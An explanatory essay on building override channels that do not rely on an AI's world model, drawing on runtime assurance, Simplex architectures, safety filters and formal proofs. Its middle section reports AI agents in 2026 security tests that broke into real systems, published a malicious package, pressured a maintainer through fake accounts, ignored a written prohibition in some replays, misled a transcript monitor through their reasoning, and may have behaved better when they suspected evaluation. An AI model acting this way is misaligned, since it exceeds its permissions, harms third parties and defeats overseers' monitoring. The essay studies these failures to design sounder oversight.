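# Override channels that do not depend on an AI's world model: lessons from runtime assurance

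## What an override channel is, and where an AI's beliefs can enter it

An override channel is a means of stopping or correcting an automated system while it runs. The emergency stop button on a factory robot and the brake that a remote operator can apply to a driverless car are both override channels. The channel includes the sensor or person that notices the danger, the wire or message that transmits the command, and the machinery that executes it. Many override channels for AI systems depend partly on the AI itself. For example, the AI may have to read an instruction that an operator types, or it may be trained to halt when it notices that something has gone wrong. Such a channel works only while the AI perceives and interprets its situation correctly, yet the need to stop an AI is often greatest when it has misread its situation.

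Suppose a driverless car is on a test track that ends in a wall. Its *primary controller* normally steers, accelerates and brakes. This controller is a capable learned system, but it is too complicated for anyone to verify in full. A *monitor* checks the car's state, or the action the primary controller proposes, and decides whether to intervene. If it does, a *backup controller* takes over. In this case, the backup only needs to be able to brake hard.

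The primary controller plans with a *world model*, which is whatever a system uses to represent its surroundings and predict the effects of its actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models from implicit ones. In an explicit model, an encoder compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. A memory retains information from earlier images, so the wall stays in the representation when a post hides it. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state for any candidate action, and the car can chain these predictions to simulate several seconds of driving before it moves. An implicit model has no separate predictor that an engineer could remove and inspect. The regularities it uses for prediction are somewhere in a large network's learned representations, as is usual for language models.

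Saying that an AI "believes" the road is clear means that its world model represents the road as clear and that it acts on that representation. This makes no claim about whether the AI has inner experience. A false belief can result from an attack as well as from an honest mistake. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can corrupt a learned world model.

### Trigger, path, response and anticipation

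An override channel has a *trigger* that sets it off, a *path* that carries the command, and a *response*, which is what the machine then does. An AI's false belief can affect each of them.

Suppose the wall at the end of the track is mirrored, and the car's world model represents it as more road. If the trigger depends on the car's own perception, it never fires. Now suppose a trackside operator sees the danger and radios a stop. If the message is just another input for the primary controller to interpret, the controller has to classify it, and the open road in its world model is some evidence that the message is interference, a drill or a forgery. The error about the wall can therefore cause an error about the command. Even if the car accepts the command as genuine, it can respond badly. It could pull over onto a verge where a track marshal is standing, because its world model represents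 the verge as empty.

The possibility of an override can also influence what the AI plans and does before any command is sent. This effect is called *anticipation*. If training has penalised the car each time an operator intervened, the controller may learn to slow down when the operator's van is in view and speed up when it is not. This can happen without anyone designing it and without the car having anything like a wish to deceive. Operators who only ever see the slow driving will conclude that they hardly need the override. A better wire would not prevent anticipation, because an override can shape the AI's plans as soon as the AI can predict it.

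### Weak and strong bypass

Engineers call a command *in-band* when it travels through inputs that the system reads and interprets, and *out-of-band* when its route bypasses the system. A channel can bypass an AI to different degrees, and treating this as all or nothing causes much confusion.

In a *weak bypass*, the AI does not decide whether to obey. A relay in the car cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, whatever the primary controller outputs. But if the relay fires on a distance estimate that the primary controller computes, the relay still fails at the mirrored wall. In a *strong bypass*, the override has its own sensors, computing and actuation, which in the car means a separate radar, processor and line to the brakes. The AI's beliefs then cannot enter the trigger, the path or the response. They can still enter by anticipation, and the separate radar can also make mistakes.

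A near-accident shows the difference between an in-band command and a bypass, with a human pilot in the place of the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. These commands were correct and well timed, but they were in-band, and the unconscious pilot could not hear them. At about the moment of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was at least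 a weak bypass because it did not need the pilot to agree or be conscious.

### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

An AI with a mistaken view of its situation can be harder to stop than an unconscious pilot, because the AI keeps acting. In 2026, several companies found that their AI agents (language models that work through software tools over many steps) had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents with the company's Claude models. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

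In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package under a name that its fictional target was due to install. It spent most of the session getting an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security vendor's database.

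An AI's beliefs can enter an override channel through its trigger. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. Without it, and apart from a session timeout, Mythos 5 was most likely to stop only if it recognised that it had left the exercise. At one point it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but a step later it concluded that the internet was simulated. Outside the incident, the same model could usually read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic later showed the outputs of the model's tools one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so at about 1% of its steps.

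An agent's mistaken belief can enter a separate monitor through the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor that reviews agents' records after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Given only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

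Anthropic later tested this path in replays. It restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted the same user message each time, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three.

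The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later replayed that run in simulation, editing the summary that replaces earlier steps in a long task. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in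 three of 25 samples. Operators would normally put such an order in the prompt, not in a summary, so this result doesn't measure how often a model ignores its operator. It does show that a written prohibition in an AI's context can fail to stop it.

A path can also fail without any false belief being involved. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this, and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

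An AI's beliefs can also affect its response after it accepts that a target is real. Two models stopped the action in question but kept the view of their surroundings that had led to it. When one line stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An unreleased research model, given only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, attacked nothing, but in every replay it began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic concluded that a model in this position could easily mistake the next real system for a simulated one.

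The evidence on anticipation is thinner. When Mythos 5 was asked whether its actions might do real harm, 13% of its answers were that they might. The figure rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better in AISI's replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it improved partly because it reasoned that it might be under evaluation. If they are right, the tests are a poor guide to how restrained it is elsewhere.

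False belief may be the wrong diagnosis. In July Anthropic thought the models had been misinformed and had acted, "arguably reasonably", on what they had been told. By September it had withdrawn much of this, and it regretted having inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. The replays supported this change of view. Just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, said in 89% of its answers that it was attacking a real company and in 75% that it had authorisation. Its mistake was about permission, since a record showing that the company was years old changed little, whereas an operator's note forbidding access stopped it completely.

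These replays start in the middle of an attack, use simulated tool outputs and rely on AI graders, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. An override channel that works only once the AI reaches the right conclusion may be delayed for a long time, whether the AI is sincerely wrong or interprets the evidence in a way that favours finishing the task.

Models do sometimes realise that their targets are real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in a similar test in May 2026 and stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own when it recognised a company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Both models had already broken in by the time they stopped. A sealed network would not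 have depended on anyone realising that the targets were real, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its incidents. Sealed networks can also fail, as OpenAI showed that same July when it disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

### Runtime assurance and corrigibility

*Runtime assurance* keeps a system safe by checking it while it runs and intervening when necessary, instead of proving the whole system safe beforehand. The mechanism receives the system's current state and the primary controller's proposed action, and outputs the action the machine will perform. It passes the proposed action through unless that would endanger safety. Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at distance *d* and speed *v*, and its strongest braking is *a*. The *constraint set* contains the states that currently break no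 safety rule, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the car can keep that rule for all future time, so it requires *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). Under full braking both sides shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays inside it until it stops. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is within the constraint set but far outside the safe set, since with braking of 8 metres per second squared it would need about 125 metres to stop. None of this refers to how the primary controller works, so the guarantee holds for any primary controller, learned or human. But it holds only as far as the designers' model of the car is accurate. On a wet track *a* is smaller, so a safe set calculated for dry asphalt would include states that are unsafe. Runtime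 assurance therefore depends on a simpler model that people can inspect, instead of on the AI's world model.

*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating them. A corrigible car would brake on the operator's command even if its world model showed an open road, and it would not avoid the stretches of track where the operator's radio works. Corrigibility therefore addresses the problem of an AI anticipating an override and avoiding it, which separate wiring cannot prevent. But the disposition is part of the AI, and the AI still has to recognise a correction as a correction. One result from Anthropic's study is modestly encouraging. When the research model's instructions included a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone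 down.

There are three views of how to build an override channel. One is that it should hand control to a separate, simpler controller, as the Simplex architecture does in aerospace. Another is that it should cut the AI's power, computing or network access without putting another controller in the AI's place. The third is that the AI itself must be designed to accept shutdown, which is the aim of formal work on the shutdown problem.

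A plain cut-off assumes that the machine is safe once stopped, which is true of the car on its track but not of an aircraft in flight. A backup controller needs a monitor that can recognise danger without relying on a world model as fallible as the AI's. The monitor must fire early enough to help but rarely enough to be tolerable, and it must stay independent of the system it watches through years of use and modification. Those who would rather work on the AI's dispositions doubt that such a monitor is available for the systems that matter most. The car has a position, a speed and a braking distance, but it is not obvious what the equivalents are when an agent uploads a package to a public repository.

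## The first view: hand control to a separate, simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is a runtime assurance design that switches control from an untrusted primary controller to a trusted backup. Proving that a capable primary controller will never do harm is expensive and, for a large neural network, usually impossible. A backup that only has to keep the machine safe can be small enough to verify fully. If the backup can always take over in time, the system's safety no longer depends on verifying the primary controller.

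### From factory upgrades to a general rule

Simplex was developed to solve a problem in factory maintenance. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The change needed only simple edits to the control logic, but the line manager did not want it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down. Many industrial and defence systems kept outdated software for similar reasons. The three engineers wanted to make it possible to install a new controller in a running plant without its bugs causing damage.

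The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Copies share their design errors, so this protects only against broken hardware. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

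Sha and colleagues stopped requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers are *analytically redundant* if their outputs may differ but both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. Some requirements concern performance, such as response time. The safety requirements rule out states of the plant (the machine under control) that involve damage or injury. All the requirements refer to inputs, outputs or the plant. Sha and colleagues left out the controllers' internal states so that programs built in quite different ways could meet the same requirements. For an AI system, this means specifying the override without reference to what the AI believes.

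In a 2001 paper, Sha turned the idea into a general argument about reliability. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Foo lists its three postulates: complexity causes bugs, bugs are not all equal (so extra effort brings diminishing returns), and budgets are finite. One formula that fits all three is *R* = exp(−*kCt*/*E*), where *R* is the chance that a program runs for time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on the program, and *k* is a constant.

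The formula is evidence against the popular idea that diversity by itself makes software robust. Suppose a team can write one program with a 90% chance of completing its mission. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, the formula gives each version a 73% chance, and a majority vote among them succeeds 82% of the time. The vote beats the single program only if that program's chance of success is already above about 96% and the three versions fail independently. No known method can ensure that independence. Another scheme, the *recovery block*, tries the versions in turn until one passes an acceptance test. With the same three versions and a perfect test, it succeeds 98% of the time, because only one version has to work. The gain depends on the test, and Sha acknowledged that a perfect test is hard to achieve in practice.

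Reducing complexity works better than writing more versions. A component a tenth as complex as the original, written by a third of the team, has a 97% chance of completing the mission by the same formula. Sha concluded that a reliable system needs a simple core that guarantees its critical functions, whatever else the system includes. He illustrates this with sorting a list. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They can run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort, which confirms the order in a single pass if quicksort worked and slowly corrects it otherwise. This works only if the worst quicksort can do is leave the items in the wrong order. If it deleted an item, bubble sort would sort the remaining items without restoring the missing one.

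The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, generalised Simplex into a technique for combining any two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### The control loop

A Simplex system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the plant's state *x*, which for a vehicle is its position and speed. The primary controller computes a desired command, and the backup controller computes its own command from the same state so that one is always ready. The monitor predicts the plant's state after one more period under the primary's command and checks whether that state is in the safe set. If it is, the switching logic sends the primary's command to the motors and brakes. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

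Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the rule more briefly: the system switches to the backup when the plant is in danger of leaving its safety region within the next update period. In the classical design, engineers certify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup before the system runs. They don't have to certify the primary, which only supplies commands. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety doesn't become harder as the primary grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when the primary changes. They still expect designers to have some confidence in the primary, as did Sha, who wanted both controllers to be developed rigorously.

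The Robotarium is a swarm robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet. Users send in code that drives small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The staff can't check every program in advance, so a runtime assurance mechanism treats each one as a black box and corrects any command that would make robots collide. Sha's group built a similar system for an inverted pendulum. Visitors could replace the control software without stopping the pendulum, and could plant bugs on purpose. The system detected when control was deteriorating and took over before the pendulum fell.

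The guarantee can also hold against a primary controller that anticipates the override, because designers prove that no sequence of commands from the primary can take the plant out of the safe set. This includes commands from a controller that has learned exactly where the monitor will intervene and operates right up to that limit. The proof doesn't cover other routes, such as tampering with the monitor's sensors, or hazards that the designers left out of the constraint set. Some researchers also run the mechanism while a controller is still learning. The usual alternative is to penalise unsafe actions during training, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee about how the controller will behave in operation. How best to combine the mechanism with training is still an open question.

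### The safe set, worked for a vehicle and a wall

The monitor's test is the difficult part. It has to use the safe set because the constraint set includes states from which a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues define the safe set using *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the plant, once inside the set, stays there as long as that controller is running. A safe set is any part of the constraint set that is forward invariant under the backup controller. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on which backup is available and how powerful the actuators are. A better backup enlarges the safe set, up to a limit called the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which some possible sequence of commands would keep the plant within the constraint set forever.

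The tutorial's standard example is a vehicle driving towards a wall. The wall is at position *x*₁ = 0, and the vehicle approaches from negative positions at speed *x*₂. The controller sets an acceleration *u* between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). The constraint set is *x*₁ ≤ 0, and the backup controller brakes fully.

In these terms, the braking-distance condition from the test track is *x*₂²/2 ≤ −*x*₁. This is the same as *h* ≥ 0, where

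*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂²

whenever the vehicle is moving towards the wall. When it is at rest or backing away, *h* is simply −*x*₁. The set of states with *h* ≥ 0 is the whole viability kernel here, since no permitted command brakes harder than the backup.

The switching condition follows from how *h* changes over time, which is d*h*/d*t* = −2*x*₂(1 + *u*). Under full braking this is zero, so the margin stays constant. Under any other command the margin shrinks, fastest at full throttle. Over a period of length *τ* at constant *u*, position increases by *x*₂*τ* + *uτ*²/2 and speed by *uτ*, so *h* falls by exactly (1 + *u*)*τ*(2*x*₂ + *uτ*). The monitor should accept a command only if *h* is at least that large. For full throttle and a period of 0.1 seconds, the condition is *h* ≥ 0.4*x*₂ + 0.02.

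Suppose the primary controller always proposes full throttle, and the vehicle is at *x*₁ = −2 with speed 1.9. Then *h* = 4 − 3.61 = 0.39. The state is safe, since braking would take 1.805 units of distance and 2 are available. But the condition requires *h* to be at least 0.78, so the monitor has to reject the command while the state is still safe. If it accepted the command, the vehicle would be at −1.805 with speed 2.0 one period later, and *h* would be −0.39. Braking would then take 2.0 units with only 1.805 left, so even if the monitor switched at that point, the vehicle would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.62.

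Hobbs and colleagues' algorithm for this case applies the same test, accepting a command only if it leads to a state in the safe set. The inequality in a formula elsewhere in their tutorial appears to be reversed. The formula activates the backup when *h* ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is a small margin, which would put the backup in charge deep inside the safe set and leave the primary in charge at the edge. The backup should take over when *h* ≤ *ε*. The margin must also be at least the largest possible fall in *h* over one period, which is 0.82 for speeds up to 2.

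### Computing the region beforehand, or simulating the recovery

A monitor that evaluates a formula such as *h* uses *explicit* switching. The designers work out the safe region before the system runs, and the monitor only checks whether a state is in it. Working out the region takes a line of algebra for the vehicle, but it is harder for most machines because they have many more state variables.

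Sha's method for harder cases starts from the plant's limits on speed, temperature and so on, which enclose a many-sided region of admissible states. The designers look inside this region for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control. The plant can't leave a region where the function is below some fixed value if the function falls everywhere on that region's boundary.

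Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a spring with a damper, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The function *V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂² has a rate of change of −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is never positive, so the ellipse *V* ≤ 1 is a safe set. It covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the states outside it would also be safe, but the monitor keeps the primary controller from using them. Explicit regions typically exclude some safe states, and they tend to become more conservative as systems grow more complex.

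Sha's group used optimisation software to find the largest such ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. According to Foo, a simple controller designed for stability usually has a larger region than the high-performance one, so staying inside it barely restricts the primary controller. For chemical processes, where precise models are rare, engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

*Implicit* switching checks each command by simulation, so designers don't need to describe the whole safe set. In each period, the monitor predicts the state that the primary's command would lead to and simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command if every simulated state is in the constraint set and the last one is in the *backup set*, a smaller region that the designers already know to be safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, the backup set contains every state in which the vehicle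 is short of the wall and either stopped or moving away from it. From −1.805 at speed 2.0, simulated braking ends 0.195 units beyond the wall, so the monitor rejects the command, the same result the formula gave.

Too short a simulation makes the vehicle slow but not unsafe. If the simulation covers only one second, the monitor will never let this vehicle go faster than 1, even with the wall miles away, because a faster vehicle would still be moving forward when the simulation ended. Designers can lengthen the simulation, which takes more computing and makes the predictions less accurate, or work out a larger backup set beforehand. Implicit switching adapts more easily than an explicit region, which would need recomputing for a new obstacle or a changed load, while implicit switching only requires new simulation parameters.

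Simulation also allows the backup controller to be unverified. It could even be a neural network. In each period the backup proposes a recovery path, and the monitor checks it by simulation. If the path passes, the system stores it. If a later proposal fails, the system follows the last stored path, which has already passed the check, until it reaches the backup set. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as one of two schools of thought, the other being to verify the backup itself as heavily as possible. Both approaches need at least one part simple enough to trust. When the backup is unverified, that part is the monitor, including the plant model it uses for simulation.

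### Giving control back

The switching logic must also determine when to return control to the primary controller. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the monitor's test passes again. The table below shows how this can go wrong for the vehicle when the primary controller still commands full throttle in every period.

| Time (s) | Position | Speed | *h* now | *h* after one more period of throttle | Command sent |
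|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −2.185 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 0.39 | full throttle |
| 0.1 | −2.000 | 1.9 | 0.39 | −0.39 | full braking |
| 1.0 | −0.695 | 1.0 | 0.39 | −0.03 | full braking |
| 1.1 | −0.600 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.01 | full throttle |
| 1.2 | −0.505 | 1.0 | 0.01 | −0.41 | full braking |

After one second of braking, the vehicle is slow enough for the test to pass, and the primary gets one period of throttle before the backup takes over again. The vehicle then brakes to a stop 0.005 units from the wall. It then moves back and forth indefinitely within 0.015 units of the wall, alternating two periods of full throttle with two of full power in the other direction. This never breaks the safety rule, but it does nothing useful.

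Rapid alternation like this is called *chatter*. It wears out actuators, can interrupt on-board equipment, and can make a vehicle unpleasant to ride in. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter test for returning control than for taking it away. Another is to blend the two commands gradually as the plant nears the boundary.

A *latched* design keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed length of time, a particular state of the plant, or a decision by a human operator. If the vehicle in the table latched at 0.1 seconds and released only at rest, it would stop at −0.195, and a person could find out why the primary had been driving at the wall. This is an advantage for an AI system because whatever caused the primary controller's error may persist after the state becomes safe again. The drawback is a longer interruption. Hobbs and colleagues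 distinguish *recovery controllers*, which deal with the emergency and hand control back as soon as they can, from *reversionary controllers*, which take over the rest of the task at lower performance. A reversionary controller avoids the question of when to trust the primary again, but it has to be capable enough to finish the task, which makes it harder to keep simple.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

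A *safety filter* does not choose between two controllers. It changes the primary's command by as little as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call their version an active set invariance filter. In each period it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the desired one that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0,

where *α* is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Well inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. The closer the plant gets to the boundary, the more slowly *h* may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A function *h* for which some permitted command always satisfies this condition is called a *control barrier function*.

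For the vehicle, the condition becomes *u* ≤ *α*(*h*)/(2*x*₂) − 1. At position −2 and speed 1.9, choosing *α*(*h*) = *h* limits acceleration to about −0.90, which is nearly full braking. Choosing *α*(*h*) = 5*h* limits it to about −0.49, which leaves more of the braking for later. At position −4 and the same speed, *α*(*h*) = *h* already cuts the throttle from 1 to about 0.16, while neither *α*(*h*) = 5*h* nor the switch would intervene. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, but the designer's choice of *α* determines how early the condition takes effect.

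Because the correction grows gradually, the filter avoids chatter. It needs more computing than a switch because it solves an optimisation problem in every period, and it also needs the derivatives of *h*. If the designers set *h* to the distance to the wall, −*x*₁, its rate of change would be −*x*₂, which doesn't contain *u*, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Using the braking distance makes *h* depend on speed, so its rate of change depends on acceleration and therefore on *u*.

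An explicit filter is the only one of the tutorial's four basic algorithms that can run without a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup, in case a gust of wind or a modelling error pushes the plant into a state where no command satisfies the condition. Filters of this kind already run on legged robots, robotic arms and lane-keeping systems. Unlike a latched switch, however, a filter leaves the primary controller in control with its mistaken picture of the world and corrects that controller's commands again in every period, which is a drawback for an override channel.

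### What Simplex still has to trust

Simplex moves trust from the primary controller to a few smaller parts. If a second assurance system checked the first, it would need checking by a third, so supporters of Simplex try to keep the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify directly. Regulators have begun to accept this approach, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft based on Simplex.

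Keeping these parts simple becomes harder when a machine has several backups. Phan and colleagues study a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the mission planner's backup sends the rover to the last power station it visited. The battery threshold assumes that the trip back will use no more energy than the trip out, but only the navigation backup guarantees this. If the planner switches to its backup and navigation does not, the rover may run out of power on the way, even though each has its own Simplex system. Phan and colleagues therefore make the two switch together.

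Different hazards can also call for incompatible responses. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone at the same time. One experimental system described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter the forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. A single integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would be a much larger program to build and verify.

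The model of the plant also has to be right, as with the car on the wet track. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original design may fail when physical damage changes how the machine responds. If worn brakes cut the vehicle's deceleration from 1 to 0.8, stopping from speed 1.9 takes about 2.26 units of distance. At position −2, the monitor would still calculate *h* = 0.39 and report that the vehicle could stop, though a collision was already unavoidable. RSimplex modifies the architecture to handle software and physical failures that occur together.

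Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the whole job, since designers can then use that controller alone. They also advise against it when little is at stake, because the extra mechanism adds cost, more components that can fail and more places for an attacker to get in. The case for Simplex is therefore strongest where failure would be serious and only a complex controller can do the work, which is also where designers most want to use AI.

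Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones whose controllers include language models and other large pretrained models. They describe it as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned controller may propose anything, but its commands reach the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. They suggest combining a filter, which corrects a single bad action, with a switch, which hands control to a verified backup when the assumptions behind the learned controller have failed.

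Their monitor reads position and speed, but it also uses a symbolic world model, a structured description of objects and their relations that large pretrained models help to build from sensor data. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors inevitably spread into such descriptions, and they want the interface to report its uncertainty. If the description leaves out the wall and the interface reports no uncertainty, the monitor will fail as the relay did at the mirrored wall. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that each controller could measure the plant for itself. A monitor that gets its state information from the learned system's description has only a weak bypass, however simple its backup controller is.

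## What has been proved about monitors, and on what assumptions

Engineers call a monitor verified when they have a proof that a mathematical model of the system never breaks the safety rule, and evidence that the real code, sensors and actuators behave as the model describes. The model consists of equations for the machine and rules for the software. A computer can check every step of the proof, but evidence that the model matches reality can come only from tests and measurements, which cover only the cases somebody tried. A verified monitor can therefore fail even if its proof is correct.

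### NASA's theorem about Simplex

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has formalised Simplex in PVS, a program for writing and checking proofs. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe the machine and its software together as a *hybrid program*, which combines continuous motion with discrete steps such as a switch. They write α for the machine under its primary controller, β for the machine under its backup, *S* for the safety rule, *M* for the condition that the monitor tests, and *τ* for the longest time between two tests. The whole system is then

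((?*M*; *m*(α)) ∪ (?¬*M*; β))∗

Here ?*M* means "continue only if *M* holds", ∪ is a choice between two branches, and the star means any number of repetitions. The term *m*(α) is the primary controller running for at most *τ* before the next test. The theorem guarantees *S* in every run of this program if the designers can find a condition *G* for which they prove three things:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
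2. *S* ⊢ [*m*(α)](*S* ∧ (*M* ∨ *G*)). From a safe state, whatever the primary does between tests, *S* still holds at the end, and so does *M* or *G*.
3. *G* ⊢ [β∗]*S*. From any state where *G* holds, the backup preserves *S* for as long as it runs.

For the car approaching a wall, *G* is the braking-distance condition *h* ≥ 0, and *M* is the stricter switching condition, which is *h* ≥ 0.4*x*₂ + 0.02 when the test runs every 0.1 seconds.

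The primary controller can remain a black box. In the team's own braking example, it is an unspecified function whose only restriction is a maximum acceleration, which an engine's limited power could enforce on a neural network. The other assumptions are more demanding:

- **State measurement.** *M* tests the true position and speed, since the model has no sensor that could report anything else.
- **Dynamics.** The equations describe the machine exactly, so the brakes always deliver their full force.
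- **Reaction time.** The monitor never goes longer than *τ* without a test, and the backup takes effect immediately.
- **Backup.** Designers have to prove the third condition afresh for every machine.

Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. But they discovered one practical requirement, the limit on *τ* in the braking example, only while working on the proof.

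*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by the same team, applies the framework to drones. In one example, an untrusted controller flies a fixed-wing drone inside a circle. If the drone leaves the circle, the backup turns it around and flies it back to the centre. The surrounding warning zone must be as wide as the distance the drone can cover in *τ* plus twice its largest turning radius. For a drone limited to 20 metres per second in each of two directions, with a test every half second and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the zone must be about 127 metres wide. The equations assume a known turn rate and no wind.

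The framework also covers returning control to the primary. The safety theorem for this case holds for every run, but the theorem about regaining control shows only that some run of the backup restores *M*.

Another example shows why a proof needs separate evidence that the code matches it. One drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. Suppose the follower can close the gap at up to 10 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the gap twice a second. The gap can shrink by 5 metres before the monitor reacts and by 10 more during braking, so the monitor should switch to braking while the gap is still 15 metres above the minimum. The formula printed in the paper gives about 9.4 metres. It appears to contain an error, since its result shrinks as checks become less frequent, when it should grow. PVS certifies only the formal file it reads,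 so the proof would not cover code that copies a misprint from the paper.

### A backup that needs no advance proof

NASA's third condition is often the hardest to prove, because good recovery controllers can be as complicated as the primary. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check in every control period. They work out in full the idea of a stored recovery path that Hobbs and colleagues describe:

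1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup extends it into a plan, a list of commands that starts with the primary's and ends in a recovery.
3. The decision module, which combines the monitor and the switching logic, simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is permitted, and would remain so if the machine repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the one in store. Otherwise the old plan stays.
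4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.

The vehicle from the earlier table is at position −2.185 with speed 1.8. The primary proposes full throttle, and the backup adds nineteen periods of braking followed by no acceleration. In simulation the vehicle stops 0.195 units before the wall, so the module accepts the plan and sends the throttle command. One period later the primary proposes throttle again. This time the simulated vehicle ends up beyond the wall, so the module rejects the new plan and sends the next command of the old one, which is to brake.

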